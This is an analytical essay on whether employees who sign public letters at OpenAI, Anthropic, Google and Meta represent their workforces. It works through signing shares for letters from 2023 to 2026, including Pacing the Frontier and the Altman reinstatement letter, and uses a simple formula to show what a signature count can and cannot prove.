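# Do employees who sign public letters represent the workforce of frontier AI companies?

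## The letters, and what share of staff signed them

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The relevant ones here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI research arm is Google DeepMind; and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Since 2024, current and former employees of these companies have signed several open letters about AI. An open letter is a statement to a government or a company, published with its signers' names. Some of these letters ask for new laws, and others ask for limits that the companies would have to accept. The signers know the technology from working on the inside, but how well their letters represent what AI workers think depends a good deal on how many people could have signed and did not.

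A letter is dissenting if staff ask for something their employer opposes or has not accepted, and endorsed if the company or its leaders also support the request. The same letter can be dissent for a signer at Meta and close to company policy for a signer at Anthropic, which is roughly what happened in California in 2024.

The obvious measure of support is the signing share, which is the number of current employees who signed divided by the company's total number of current employees on the same date. Neither number is easy to find. Published counts of signers often mix current and former employees, and the total depends on whom one counts as lab staff. At Google, that choice alone changes the signing share about twentyfold.

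### Two letters from 2024

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" came out in June 2024 with 13 signers. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, they wanted AI companies to set up channels for current and former staff to report concerns anonymously to independent organisations with the expertise to judge them. They argued that existing whistleblower law was not enough because it deals with illegal acts, and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated." OpenAI replied that its policy already protected employees' right to raise issues, including with government agencies, and that it had dropped the non-disparagement terms that had bound people leaving the company. The letter counts as dissent because this response fell short of what the signers wanted, but the dissent was mild, since they asked for a right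 to speak and took no position on any particular bill.

Five of the 13 signers were current employees. Four worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously, and one worked at Google DeepMind. The other eight had left their companies. OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, up from 375 that February, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter of the technology publication The Information. OpenAI kept hiring after that, so at most about 0.5% of its staff signed (four out of 770). Counting the seven former OpenAI employees as staff would nearly triple that figure, to 1.4%.

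In September 2024, current and former AI company staff published a second letter, in support of California's Senate Bill 1047, which both chambers had passed and Governor Gavin Newsom had yet to sign or veto. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier AI companies to test for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models, roughly those costing over $100 million to train, to test whether the models could help with mass-casualty attacks or attacks on public infrastructure. It also contained whistleblower protections, which legislators had widened shortly after "A Right to Warn" appeared. Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September.

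In much of the industry, signing meant openly disagreeing with management. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation, Meta told lawmakers it would deter AI innovation in California, and Google warned that the state would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Anthropic employees who signed were disagreeing with their management much less. That August, The Markup reported that Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators made a number of amendments, including scrapping a proposed new state body for overseeing frontier models.

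The letter opened with 113 signers and soon had about 120, the figure given in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. At least 37 of them, a little under a third, were dissenting from their employers, which opposed the bill. The others included Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner, who had left Google the year before, and Rob Keele, head of legal at xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, had publicly supported the bill. Axios described Jan Leike as a former safety lead at OpenAI, but he had moved to Anthropic that spring, so he should count only towards Anthropic's share of signers.

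Exact shares can't be computed from a list like that, but rough upper limits can. If all 37 dissenters had worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI had hired nobody since late 2023, they would have made up 4.8% of its staff. Both assumptions are false and both raise the figure, so the real share was well below that unless 37 is a serious undercount. Anthropic had 300 employees in late 2023 and roughly 940 at the end of 2024, which suggests something over 700 in September. Even if the remaining 83 or so signers had all been current Anthropic employees, which Hinton and Keele plainly were not, they would have made up a bit over a tenth of its staff.

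### The military letter of February 2026

In late February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI published the third letter, in solidarity with their competitor Anthropic. Anthropic was refusing to let the US government use its models for surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI. The staff called on their own leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" against the Pentagon's demands.

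Neither employer had accepted those limits when the letter appeared, and Google had dropped its internal ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier, so the signers were disagreeing with their employers. But they wanted a limit on use, which a company can write into a contract. The letter is only indirect evidence of their views on regulation, because an engineer could support such a limit and oppose AI legislation, or the reverse.

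Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported that more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed by 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on the first day, some of them anonymously. The organisers said they verified signatures. These counts are minimums, since more people could sign while the letter stayed open. Axios gave a workforce of nearly 200,000 for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and an estimated workforce of under 10,000 for OpenAI. The signers were about 0.08% of staff at Google and at least 0.4% at OpenAI, so OpenAI's staff were about five times as likely to sign.

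### Pacing the Frontier

The largest letter by far, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. In it, employees of several frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. The signers worried that this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country would slow down while its competitors carried on.

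The letter asks for less than many headlines suggested. It does not ask anyone to slow down now, although some signers went further in their own comments. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one. The signature count includes people with very different views on slowing down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a round-up by the blogger Mowshowitz, includes comments from two OpenAI signers who disagree. Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while the signer who posts as viemccoy wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping."

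Signing the letter was clearly not an act of dissent at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, nearly eight weeks before its staff signed the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders also signed, and the company announced its support. OpenAI said in a statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress and that it hoped to help develop the means. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees take very little risk in signing a letter that their company helped to write and publicly supports.

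The endorsements also required little of the companies. When Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing in October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, inferred that the company would limit the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry did. That is consistent with the letter, which relies on governments and joint action from the start.

The letter is harder to classify at Google and Meta. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported official endorsements only from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, both signed. Staff at those two companies had no corporate statement supporting them, but they signed alongside very senior colleagues, which puts the letter closer to endorsed than to dissenting there as well.

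The letter drew 1,134 signatures on its first day. GitHub user akrolsmir saved and sorted a copy of the list that evening in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Of the signers, 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously, showing only their employer. Anthropic accounted for 533 signers, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The other 18 came from elsewhere, including Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Thinking Machines. Growth then slowed. *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (Le360, 2026) put the total at 1,273 on 30 July, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recorded 1,324 on 2 August, the latest exact total found. About six in seven of those 1,324 people had signed on the first day.

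The letter was for current employees, so former staff are not a problem this time. A few entries are still doubtful. One Anthropic signer is a consultant, and at least one OpenAI signer works for the OpenAI Foundation, the associated non-profit.

### From signatures to shares

On the evening of 28 July, the AI researcher Andrew Trask calculated the share of staff who had signed at three of the companies, and Mowshowitz reprinted the results. Trask searched the letter's web page for each company's name and took the headcounts from LinkedIn. His signer counts are slightly higher than akrolsmir's, perhaps because more people had signed by then or because a text search also catches company names in the comments. Using akrolsmir's counts lowers Anthropic's share only from 9.8% to 9.6%.

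The denominators matter more. The table gives Trask's shares with some alternatives, and includes the earlier letters that have a usable count of signers who were current staff. It omits the SB 1047 letter because that letter's totals mix current and former staff.

| Letter | Company | Current signers | Headcount | Signing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | OpenAI | 4 | 770 (late 2023) | at most 0.5% |
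| Military use, February 2026, first day | OpenAI | over 40 | under 10,000 | at least 0.4% |
| Military use, February 2026, first day | Google | over 160 | nearly 200,000 (all of Alphabet) | about 0.08% |
| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 (LinkedIn) | 9.8% |
| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | Anthropic | 546 | about 5,300 (company filing, 30 September) | 10.3% |
| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.3% |
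| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | Google | 199 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, DeepMind only) | 1.9% |
| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | Google | 199 | nearly 200,000 (all of Alphabet) | about 0.1% |

LinkedIn is a shaky source for headcounts. Users enter their own employer, contractors may list the company they serve, and people who leave do not always update their page. These can inflate the count, while employees with no page lower it. Anthropic's registration filing, public since late October, is a better source for that company. It gives a workforce of about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

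The figure of 5,300 employees is consistent with Anthropic's revenue. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, also reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee, or about $35 billion over twelve months for a workforce of that size. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and, according to Mowshowitz, $16.8 billion in the third quarter. That leaves a little under $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025, which is plausible for a company growing that fast.

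So LinkedIn showed more Anthropic employees in July than the company itself counted two months later. Anthropic kept hiring in between, so its true July headcount must have been lower than that later count. It had roughly 940 people at the end of 2024. If it added the same number every month from then on, it had about 4,900 in late July 2026; if it grew by the same percentage every month, it had about 4,500. On those estimates, the 546 signers were 11% or 12% of the staff. If we include the people who signed over the next five days, assuming the same proportions as on the first day, the share rises to 13% or 14%. That is the highest share that any reasonable reading of the numbers gives for any of these companies, and Anthropic is the one whose chief executive signed.

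If LinkedIn overstates OpenAI's workforce by a similar margin, the share of OpenAI staff who signed was closer to 4% than 3.3%. This is a guess, because OpenAI has no comparable filing to check against.

Google's 1.9% has a different flaw, because it divides signers from across Google by the staff of DeepMind alone. Most of the signers gave their employer simply as "Google". A few specified DeepMind, and one gave his job as a security chief for media and entertainment at Google Cloud, the company's data-centre business. If a quarter of the 199 signers worked outside DeepMind, the DeepMind share would be about 1.5%. Dividing by all of Alphabet's staff does match the groups, and gives 0.1%, but it includes a huge number of people who have nothing to do with training AI models. DeepMind's staff is the right denominator for estimating what people who build frontier models think, provided that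 somebody first removes the signers from the rest of Google.

The same difficulty arises at Meta, which Trask left out. The 62 Meta employees who signed on the first day include a content producer, a network engineer and a software engineer at Reality Labs, the virtual-reality division. They are roughly a tenth of one percent of Meta's workforce of tens of thousands.

Trask also gave a combined figure of 4% for the three companies he looked at (1,095 signers out of 26,259 employees). This figure is awkward to quote because half of the signers work at Anthropic, the smallest of the three. Without Anthropic, the share falls to 2.7%.

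Even at one company, the workforce from which signers could come changes quickly. If Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, then at least four in five of its current staff joined after the SB 1047 letter. They could not have signed it as Anthropic employees, so any evidence the letter gives about Anthropic's workforce applies to the much smaller company it was then.

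## Who signs a public letter, and what the count can prove

To estimate how many employees agree with a letter from the share who signed it, we need to know how likely people are to sign a letter they agree with. We found no measurement of this for any of the AI letters, and the conclusions vary widely depending on what we assume.

### From signatures to support

Let p be the share of staff who agree with a letter. Of the people who agree, a fraction a sign it, which is the signing rate among supporters. Of everyone else, a fraction b sign anyway. The signing share f is then

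f = pa + (1 − p)b

and solving for p gives

p = (f − b) / (a − b)

provided that supporters are likelier to sign than other people are.

If 400 people at a company of 1,000 agree with a letter, and a quarter of them sign along with 1% of the other 600, the letter gets signatures from 106 people, or 10.6% of staff. A reader could calculate from that 10.6% that 40% of staff agree, but only by knowing both signing rates.

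Suppose first that nobody signs a letter they disagree with. Then b is zero, and p is f divided by a. The signing share is a lower bound on support, because every signer is a supporter. Support could be anywhere from that share up to 100%, depending on how many supporters didn't sign. The shares of 28 July 2026 imply the following levels of support at three signing rates.

| Company | Signing share | Support if 1 supporter in 5 signs | Support if 1 in 10 signs | Support if 1 in 20 signs |
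|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 49% | 98% | impossible |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 16.5% | 33% | 66% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 9.5% | 19% | 38% |

The count rules out only one cell in the table, the one that assumes one in twenty supporters at Anthropic signed. At that rate, only 5% of its staff would have signed even if all of them agreed with the letter, and the actual share was higher. Every other cell is possible, so two-thirds of OpenAI's staff may agree with the letter, or only a sixth.

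The gap between companies is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's share of signers is three times OpenAI's, but agreement could be equally common at both. If 66% of staff agreed at each company and one supporter in twenty signed at OpenAI, only about three in twenty would have to sign at Anthropic to reach its 9.8%. That difference in willingness to sign is plausible, since Anthropic's chief executive signed near the top of the list.

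Some people may also sign without agreeing, because their manager has signed or a friend asked them to. If 20% of supporters at Anthropic signed, along with 5% of everyone else there, support would be 32%, instead of the 49% implied if only supporters signed. If everyone were equally likely to sign regardless of their views, the count would give no information about support, not even a lower bound.

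Signatures from employees who don't agree with a letter are mainly a concern when their employer endorses it. Few people would defy their employer over a demand they don't believe in, so the number who sign a dissenting letter is a much firmer lower bound on how many employees agree with it. But that number tends to be very small. Four OpenAI employees signed "A Right to Warn", which shows only that at least four people at the company agreed with it.

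### Why people who agree don't sign

The best-documented deterrent is money. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned. It has since dropped these non-disparagement terms, which got it into trouble in May 2024, according to Drew in The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left, risking about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders who raise concerns. AIWI also repeats an estimate from the online forum LessWrong that these agreements had bound more than 500 former employees.

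The agreements applied to departing employees, so current employees did not break one by signing a letter. Still, anyone who hoped to leave with their shares could see what might happen to critics. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came out only weeks after the policy became public. It says that some of its signers "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", and its first demand is an end to such agreements.

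OpenAI's old exit terms became a scandal two years before July 2026, so they can't explain much about who signed then. Other deterrents lasted longer. Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress from a coalition of whistleblower groups, lists confidentiality agreements and American employers' freedom to fire staff at will. Confidentiality agreements should deter petition signers less than whistleblowers, since a petition about policy reveals no secrets. But a cautious employee who is unsure what the company would count as a breach may still choose not to sign.

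Anonymity removes only some of the risk of signing. AIWI describes a case from February 2026 in which OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen leaked information. The team was looking for leakers, and there is no sign that anyone has used such a tool to identify petition signers. Staff who know about it might still hesitate to sign, even anonymously.

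The July list provides a rough test of whether fear kept employees from signing. At Google, which had not endorsed the letter, at least a third of the first day's signers withheld their names, compared with at most 21% of everyone else. This is what one would expect if caution also kept some Google supporters from signing at all. But Meta doesn't fit the pattern, since it hadn't endorsed the letter either and only 11 of its 62 signers (18%) were anonymous.

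Many employees may not have signed simply because nobody asked them to. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and Mowshowitz thought the effort had concentrated on the higher end of the workforce. Almost everyone at these companies must have known about the letter after the first day's headlines, yet few more people signed. Perhaps nearly everyone willing to sign already had, or perhaps people sign when a colleague sends them the link and rarely because they have read about a letter in the news.

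Some people share the letter's aim but dislike its text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, went through the letter clause by clause and accused it of "softpedaling". He objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it treats AI as a good thing that needs some extra care. Soares doesn't work at a frontier lab, but an employee who agreed with him might have refused to sign for that reason, and a count of signatures can't distinguish that employee from one who rejected the whole idea.

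### How signers differ from their colleagues

All of these deterrents make the count understate support. Treating the signers' opinions as typical of the staff overstates it, because people who feel strongly are more likely to sign, and so are people who work on AI risk. OpenAI's signing rate would still be 3.3% if one employee in twenty worked on safety, two-thirds of them signed, and nobody else did.

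The job titles in the saved copy of *Pacing the Frontier* show that its signers did many kinds of work. At least six of the OpenAI signers work on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Nicholas Joseph, who leads that work at Anthropic, also signed, as did recruiters and sales staff. About 50 of the 867 named signers, or 6%, have titles that mention safety, security or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

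The true proportion must be higher than 6%, and may be much higher, because most signers gave no team. Hundreds are listed as "Member of Technical Staff" or with no title. Xerxes Dotiwalla is listed only under "Google", though he writes in his comment that he has dedicated his career to AI safety. There is also no published breakdown of these workforces by job to compare the list with.

Meta is the most informative case because most of its signers gave a specific title. Roughly 40 did, and about a third of them work on safety, security or related risks. Meta's signers are clearly unusual, because a company that runs social networks and sells advertising does not have a third of its employees working on AI safety.

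The letter also seems to have spread through personal networks. The last eleven named OpenAI signers on the list all have safety-related titles, including a recruiter for safety research. If the later names are in order of signing, which is unclear, somebody probably passed the link around OpenAI's safety teams late in the signing.

Senior people are also over-represented. OpenAI's chief research officer and head of safety signed, for instance, and Mowshowitz noted that "a lot more than 4% of the biggest names signed", where 4% is the combined share for the three companies. Executives have less to fear from signing, and organisers have more reason to recruit them. This makes the list more useful for learning what leading researchers think than the overall share suggests, but it is also a reason for caution in inferring the median employee's views.

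### What a broad text does to the count

A letter can attract more signatures by asking for less. Mowshowitz, who admires the letter, identified several choices that widened its appeal: it doesn't ask for a slowdown now, it says "pacing" where earlier campaigns said "pause", and it doesn't spell out the worst dangers. Soares complained that "address emerging risks" could mean either fixing today's security failures or preventing the end of humanity, and Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate.

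In the formula, broad wording raises p because more people can agree with the text, and it probably raises a because signing commits them to less. The count therefore rises, but we learn less from each signature about what the signer wants.

Seventy of the first day's signers left comments, and several support only having the option to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, but called having the option a "no-brainer". Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing "could do more harm than good" and signed because he would rather have a researched plan than a panicked reaction to a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI offered a "conflicted endorsement" and said he firmly opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant.

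Other signers wanted far more than the letter requests. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic was one of the few commenters who plainly asked for binding rules, calling for "binding regulatory oversight of frontier AI development and deployment now". The commenters are only 6% of the signers and probably the keenest, yet few of them demanded specific regulation. A signature is good evidence that someone wants governments to prepare, but weak evidence that they would back any particular bill.

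Signers of an earlier letter agreed even less with its text. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of the signers had much hope of a pause, and they signed mostly to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

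This was a course project with a small, self-selected sample that included many academics, but its results still matter for the formula. If agreement means agreeing with the actual request, then b was well above zero for the pause letter, and the signature count was not a lower bound on support for a pause. If agreement means agreeing with the general direction, the signatures are much more reliable, since every signer who answered thought AI development was moving too fast and none would leave AI entirely to the free market. Public letters seem to be decent evidence of the general direction their signers favor, but poor evidence of the specific policy they want.

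### When economists sign petitions

Economists have signed enough petitions for researchers to compare the signatures with a survey of the profession. *Economist Petitions* (Hedengren, Klein and Milton, 2010) covers 35 American petitions from 1994 to 2009, with 10,792 signatures from 6,030 people. It classes 15 as increasing economic liberty, such as those against trade protection, and 13 as reducing it, such as those for a higher minimum wage. The other seven fit neither group.

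Very few economists signed petitions on both sides. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the researchers reported that 589 economists had signed at least three of the pro-liberty petitions, and only one of them had also signed three on the other side. The pro-liberty petitions drew almost twice as many signatures in total, so anyone judging the profession by its petitions would have concluded that free-market economists were in the majority.

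But when Klein and Stern (2007) surveyed members of the American Economic Association about 18 kinds of government intervention for *Is There a Free-Market Economist in the House?*, they found that only about 8% supported free-market principles. If that 8% had provided all the pro-liberty signatures and the other 92% all the opposing ones, the 8% would have signed at over twenty times the rate of the 92%.

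That is an overestimate, because plenty of economists who oppose tariffs are not free-marketeers and the survey's bar was high. Members had to average at least 4.0 on the policy index to count as supporters, and the mean among 264 respondents was 2.64, according to the economics website Econlib (2006). The blogger who wrote the post wasn't sure he would reach 4.0 himself. The survey also had its own nonresponse problem. But the gap is too large for these objections to explain entirely. A committed minority with good organisers can easily produce more signatures than a lukewarm majority.

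### What silence means

In the July figures, about 90% of Anthropic's staff and 97% of OpenAI's did not sign, so a sceptic could argue that most of them may disagree with the letter.

The sceptic is partly right. Signing carried little risk at either company, since management supported the letter and people could withhold their names. If 66% of OpenAI's staff agreed with it, nineteen out of twenty supporters didn't sign, though it would have taken only a few minutes. People often don't sign letters they agree with, but they are more likely to sign when they think the matter is urgent. The low count is therefore some evidence against the idea that nearly everyone at OpenAI desperately wants a slowdown mechanism. It is much weaker evidence against mild agreement, and we can't tell from it whether those who didn't sign mildly agreed, were indifferent or were opposed.

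The sceptic's rule, that not signing means disagreeing, also gives absurd results when applied to letters on the other side. In September 2024, opponents of SB 1047 published *Open Letter*, asking Governor Newsom to veto the bill. (The page is dated 2023, before the bill existed.) The letter has 228 entries, including a few duplicates. Three list Meta as the employer, one lists Google, one lists OpenAI and none lists Anthropic. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed, but as a professor at New York University. Since very few employees signed either this letter or the one supporting the bill, the rule would mean that practically everyone at these companies opposed both a veto and the bill.

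Six is far fewer than the 37 or more signers of the supporting letter whose employers opposed the bill. Opponents at Meta, Google and OpenAI had nothing to fear from signing, since their employers agreed with them, but they also had little reason to sign when company lobbyists were already making their case. The veto letter's organisers mostly recruited start-up founders, investors and academics, and no letter against the bill organised by frontier lab employees was found. An evenly divided workforce would still produce the imbalance of 37 to 6 if supporters of the bill were about six times as likely to sign as opponents.

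## The November 2023 letter that nearly all OpenAI staff signed

In November 2023, almost everyone at OpenAI signed the same letter within a day. The letter had nothing to do with AI regulation, but it seems to undercut the excuses for low signature counts on later letters, since employees of a frontier AI company evidently will sign something in huge numbers if they want it enough.

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, resigned the same day. By Monday the board had hired a replacement, Emmett Shear. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, had by then hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. That day OpenAI's staff threatened to quit and join them at Microsoft unless Altman returned and the whole board resigned. Altman was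 chief executive again by Wednesday, but Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had fired him, stayed on the board.

The staff who signed the letter defied the board, which had the legal power to run the company, but they did so alongside most of the executives they worked for.

### From 505 signatures to 747

The journalist Kara Swisher reported 505 signatures when the letter came out, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). ABC News soon obtained a copy with nearly 600 (Zahn, 2023, *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*). The Decoder (2023) quoted running totals that employees had posted, first about 650 from Lilian Weng and then 730 from Will Depue. McKay logged the count through the day in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, and WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten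 to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported 738 by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 by the end of Monday, the highest count found.

| Monday 20 November 2023 | Signers | Share of 770 staff |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 505 | 66% |
| ABC News copy | nearly 600 | up to 78% |
| Late morning | over 650 | at least 84% |
| Early afternoon | over 700 | at least 91% |
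| 5:10 p.m. Eastern | 738 | 96% |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% |

Swisher gave the total workforce as 700, which would make the first share 72%. But 700 must be too low if 747 employees eventually signed. The Associated Press had its own copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), so the true share could be a few points below 97%.

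The share of staff who had signed rose by 31 percentage points in a day. Some people may have changed their minds about the board, but most of the later signers probably hadn't seen the letter yet or were waiting to see who else would sign. Anyone who relied on the morning count would have concluded that a third of the company was refusing to sign.

### Why signing was attractive

Threatening to resign is normally risky because the employer may accept. Microsoft removed much of that risk by agreeing to hire all of OpenAI's staff at their existing pay. Other companies were also trying to recruit them. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) named Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as one of the keenest recruiters.

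Few of the signers seem to have wanted the Microsoft jobs. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises Business Insider interviews in which current and former employees called the threat to leave a bluff. Microsoft's promise was only verbal, and one employee doubted that it would replace the equity people stood to lose. Another said nobody wanted to work there. The signatures are therefore poor evidence that 747 people would have left, though they were still good leverage because the board couldn't be sure who was bluffing.

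For employees with shares to sell, signing also had almost no downside and might save a very large payout. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the offer was due to close at the start of December. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. According to Sohail, a typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, and some were worth much more. One employee told Business Insider that Altman wasn't the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake.

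Many employees were also loyal to Altman or angry with the board, which had given them no clear explanation for firing him. Three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, resigned within hours, before there was a letter to sign or an offer from Microsoft. Their resignations are much better evidence of loyalty than a signature added on Monday afternoon, after most of the company had signed.

The early signers made the choice easier for everyone after them. They included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a board member had helped fire Altman. An employee with no strong view could see that nearly all of the leadership was on the same side.

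### Accounts of pressure

Some of the employees in Business Insider's report said they had felt pressured to sign. The report doesn't name them or say how many felt that way, so it shows that pressure existed but not that it was common.

Two of the directors who fired Altman have described something similar. Helen Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him. Tasha McCauley testified in 2026 that the board had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Both women lost their seats because of the revolt and have an obvious interest in discounting it. McCauley was also repeating what others had told the board, and a phone call from a popular boss who has just lost his job may be persuasion rather than a threat.

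Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, described the opposite while the signatures were coming in. "Everyone at @OpenAI is united," he wrote. "This is not a civil war." He didn't address pressure directly, and an employee who felt pressured would have been unlikely to say so publicly that day. But his account fits how quickly people signed at least as well as the directors' accounts do.

Almost nobody refused to sign, and the best-known exception is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he agreed that the board should go but objected to details of the letter, so one of the missing signatures belonged to a partial supporter. OpenAI fired him a few months later, reportedly for leaking. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported his claim that the company had questioned him about his team's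 loyalty. Aschenbrenner blames his firing on a memo he wrote about security, so his case doesn't show that OpenAI punished people for not signing. He was also unusually willing to give up money to stay independent. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because accepting it meant signing a non-disclosure agreement.

Even without threats, a list of names puts pressure on the people who haven't signed it. Once 738 of 770 employees had signed, colleagues could work out who the other 32 or so were, and those people would be working for Altman if he came back.

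### Signers who distrusted Altman

More first-hand evidence came in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, an early funder, claimed OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Several of the letter's signers testified, and some of them had thought badly of Altman when they signed.

Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he then signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). He also had a financial reason, since his stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial (WIRED, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*). Murati testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says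 Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed only because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She considered both outcomes bad, but her signature alone did not show that.

These witnesses are not a representative sample of the signers. Musk's lawyers called Campbell because her evidence helped their case, Sutskever had since founded a rival company, and all three were explaining a decision from two and a half years earlier. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not test what the witnesses said about 2023. Their testimony does show that people could sign the letter while distrusting Altman, but not how many did.

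### How much agreement the count implies

The formula for support, p = (f − b) / (a − b), works for a letter that nearly everyone signs too. Take the afternoon count of 700 out of 770, a signing share f of 91%. If nobody signed against their own view, b is zero and at least 91% of staff agreed with the letter. Now suppose that every supporter signed, and that 80% of everyone else did too, because of the money or the pressure. Then

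p = (0.91 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.55

and a letter with signatures from nine-tenths of the company has the support of little more than half of it.

The final count of 747 signers is harder to explain by insincere signatures. If we again assume that 80% of the employees who disagreed with the letter signed it anyway, the estimate of support rises to 85%. To bring it back down to 55%, about 93% of those who disagreed would have had to sign. That is a large share, though refusing to sign was also most conspicuous by then.

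Whether 80% is plausible depends on what "agree" means. Sutskever and Campbell both agreed that Altman should return, given that the alternative was the collapse of the company, and the great majority of their colleagues probably did too. But Sutskever did not consider Altman a trustworthy chief executive and signed anyway, and plenty of others may have done the same. The count is therefore decent evidence that staff preferred Altman's return to the company's collapse, but weak evidence that they trusted him. Because people weigh the consequences of signing as well as the text, a near-unanimous letter can overstate agreement, just as a short list of names can understate it.

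### The comparison with SB 1047

Ten months later, probably no more than 4.8% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter supporting SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. One might argue that few of them supported the bill, since they had already shown that they could organise, defy the people in charge and nearly all sign a letter within a day, but did not do so for SB 1047.

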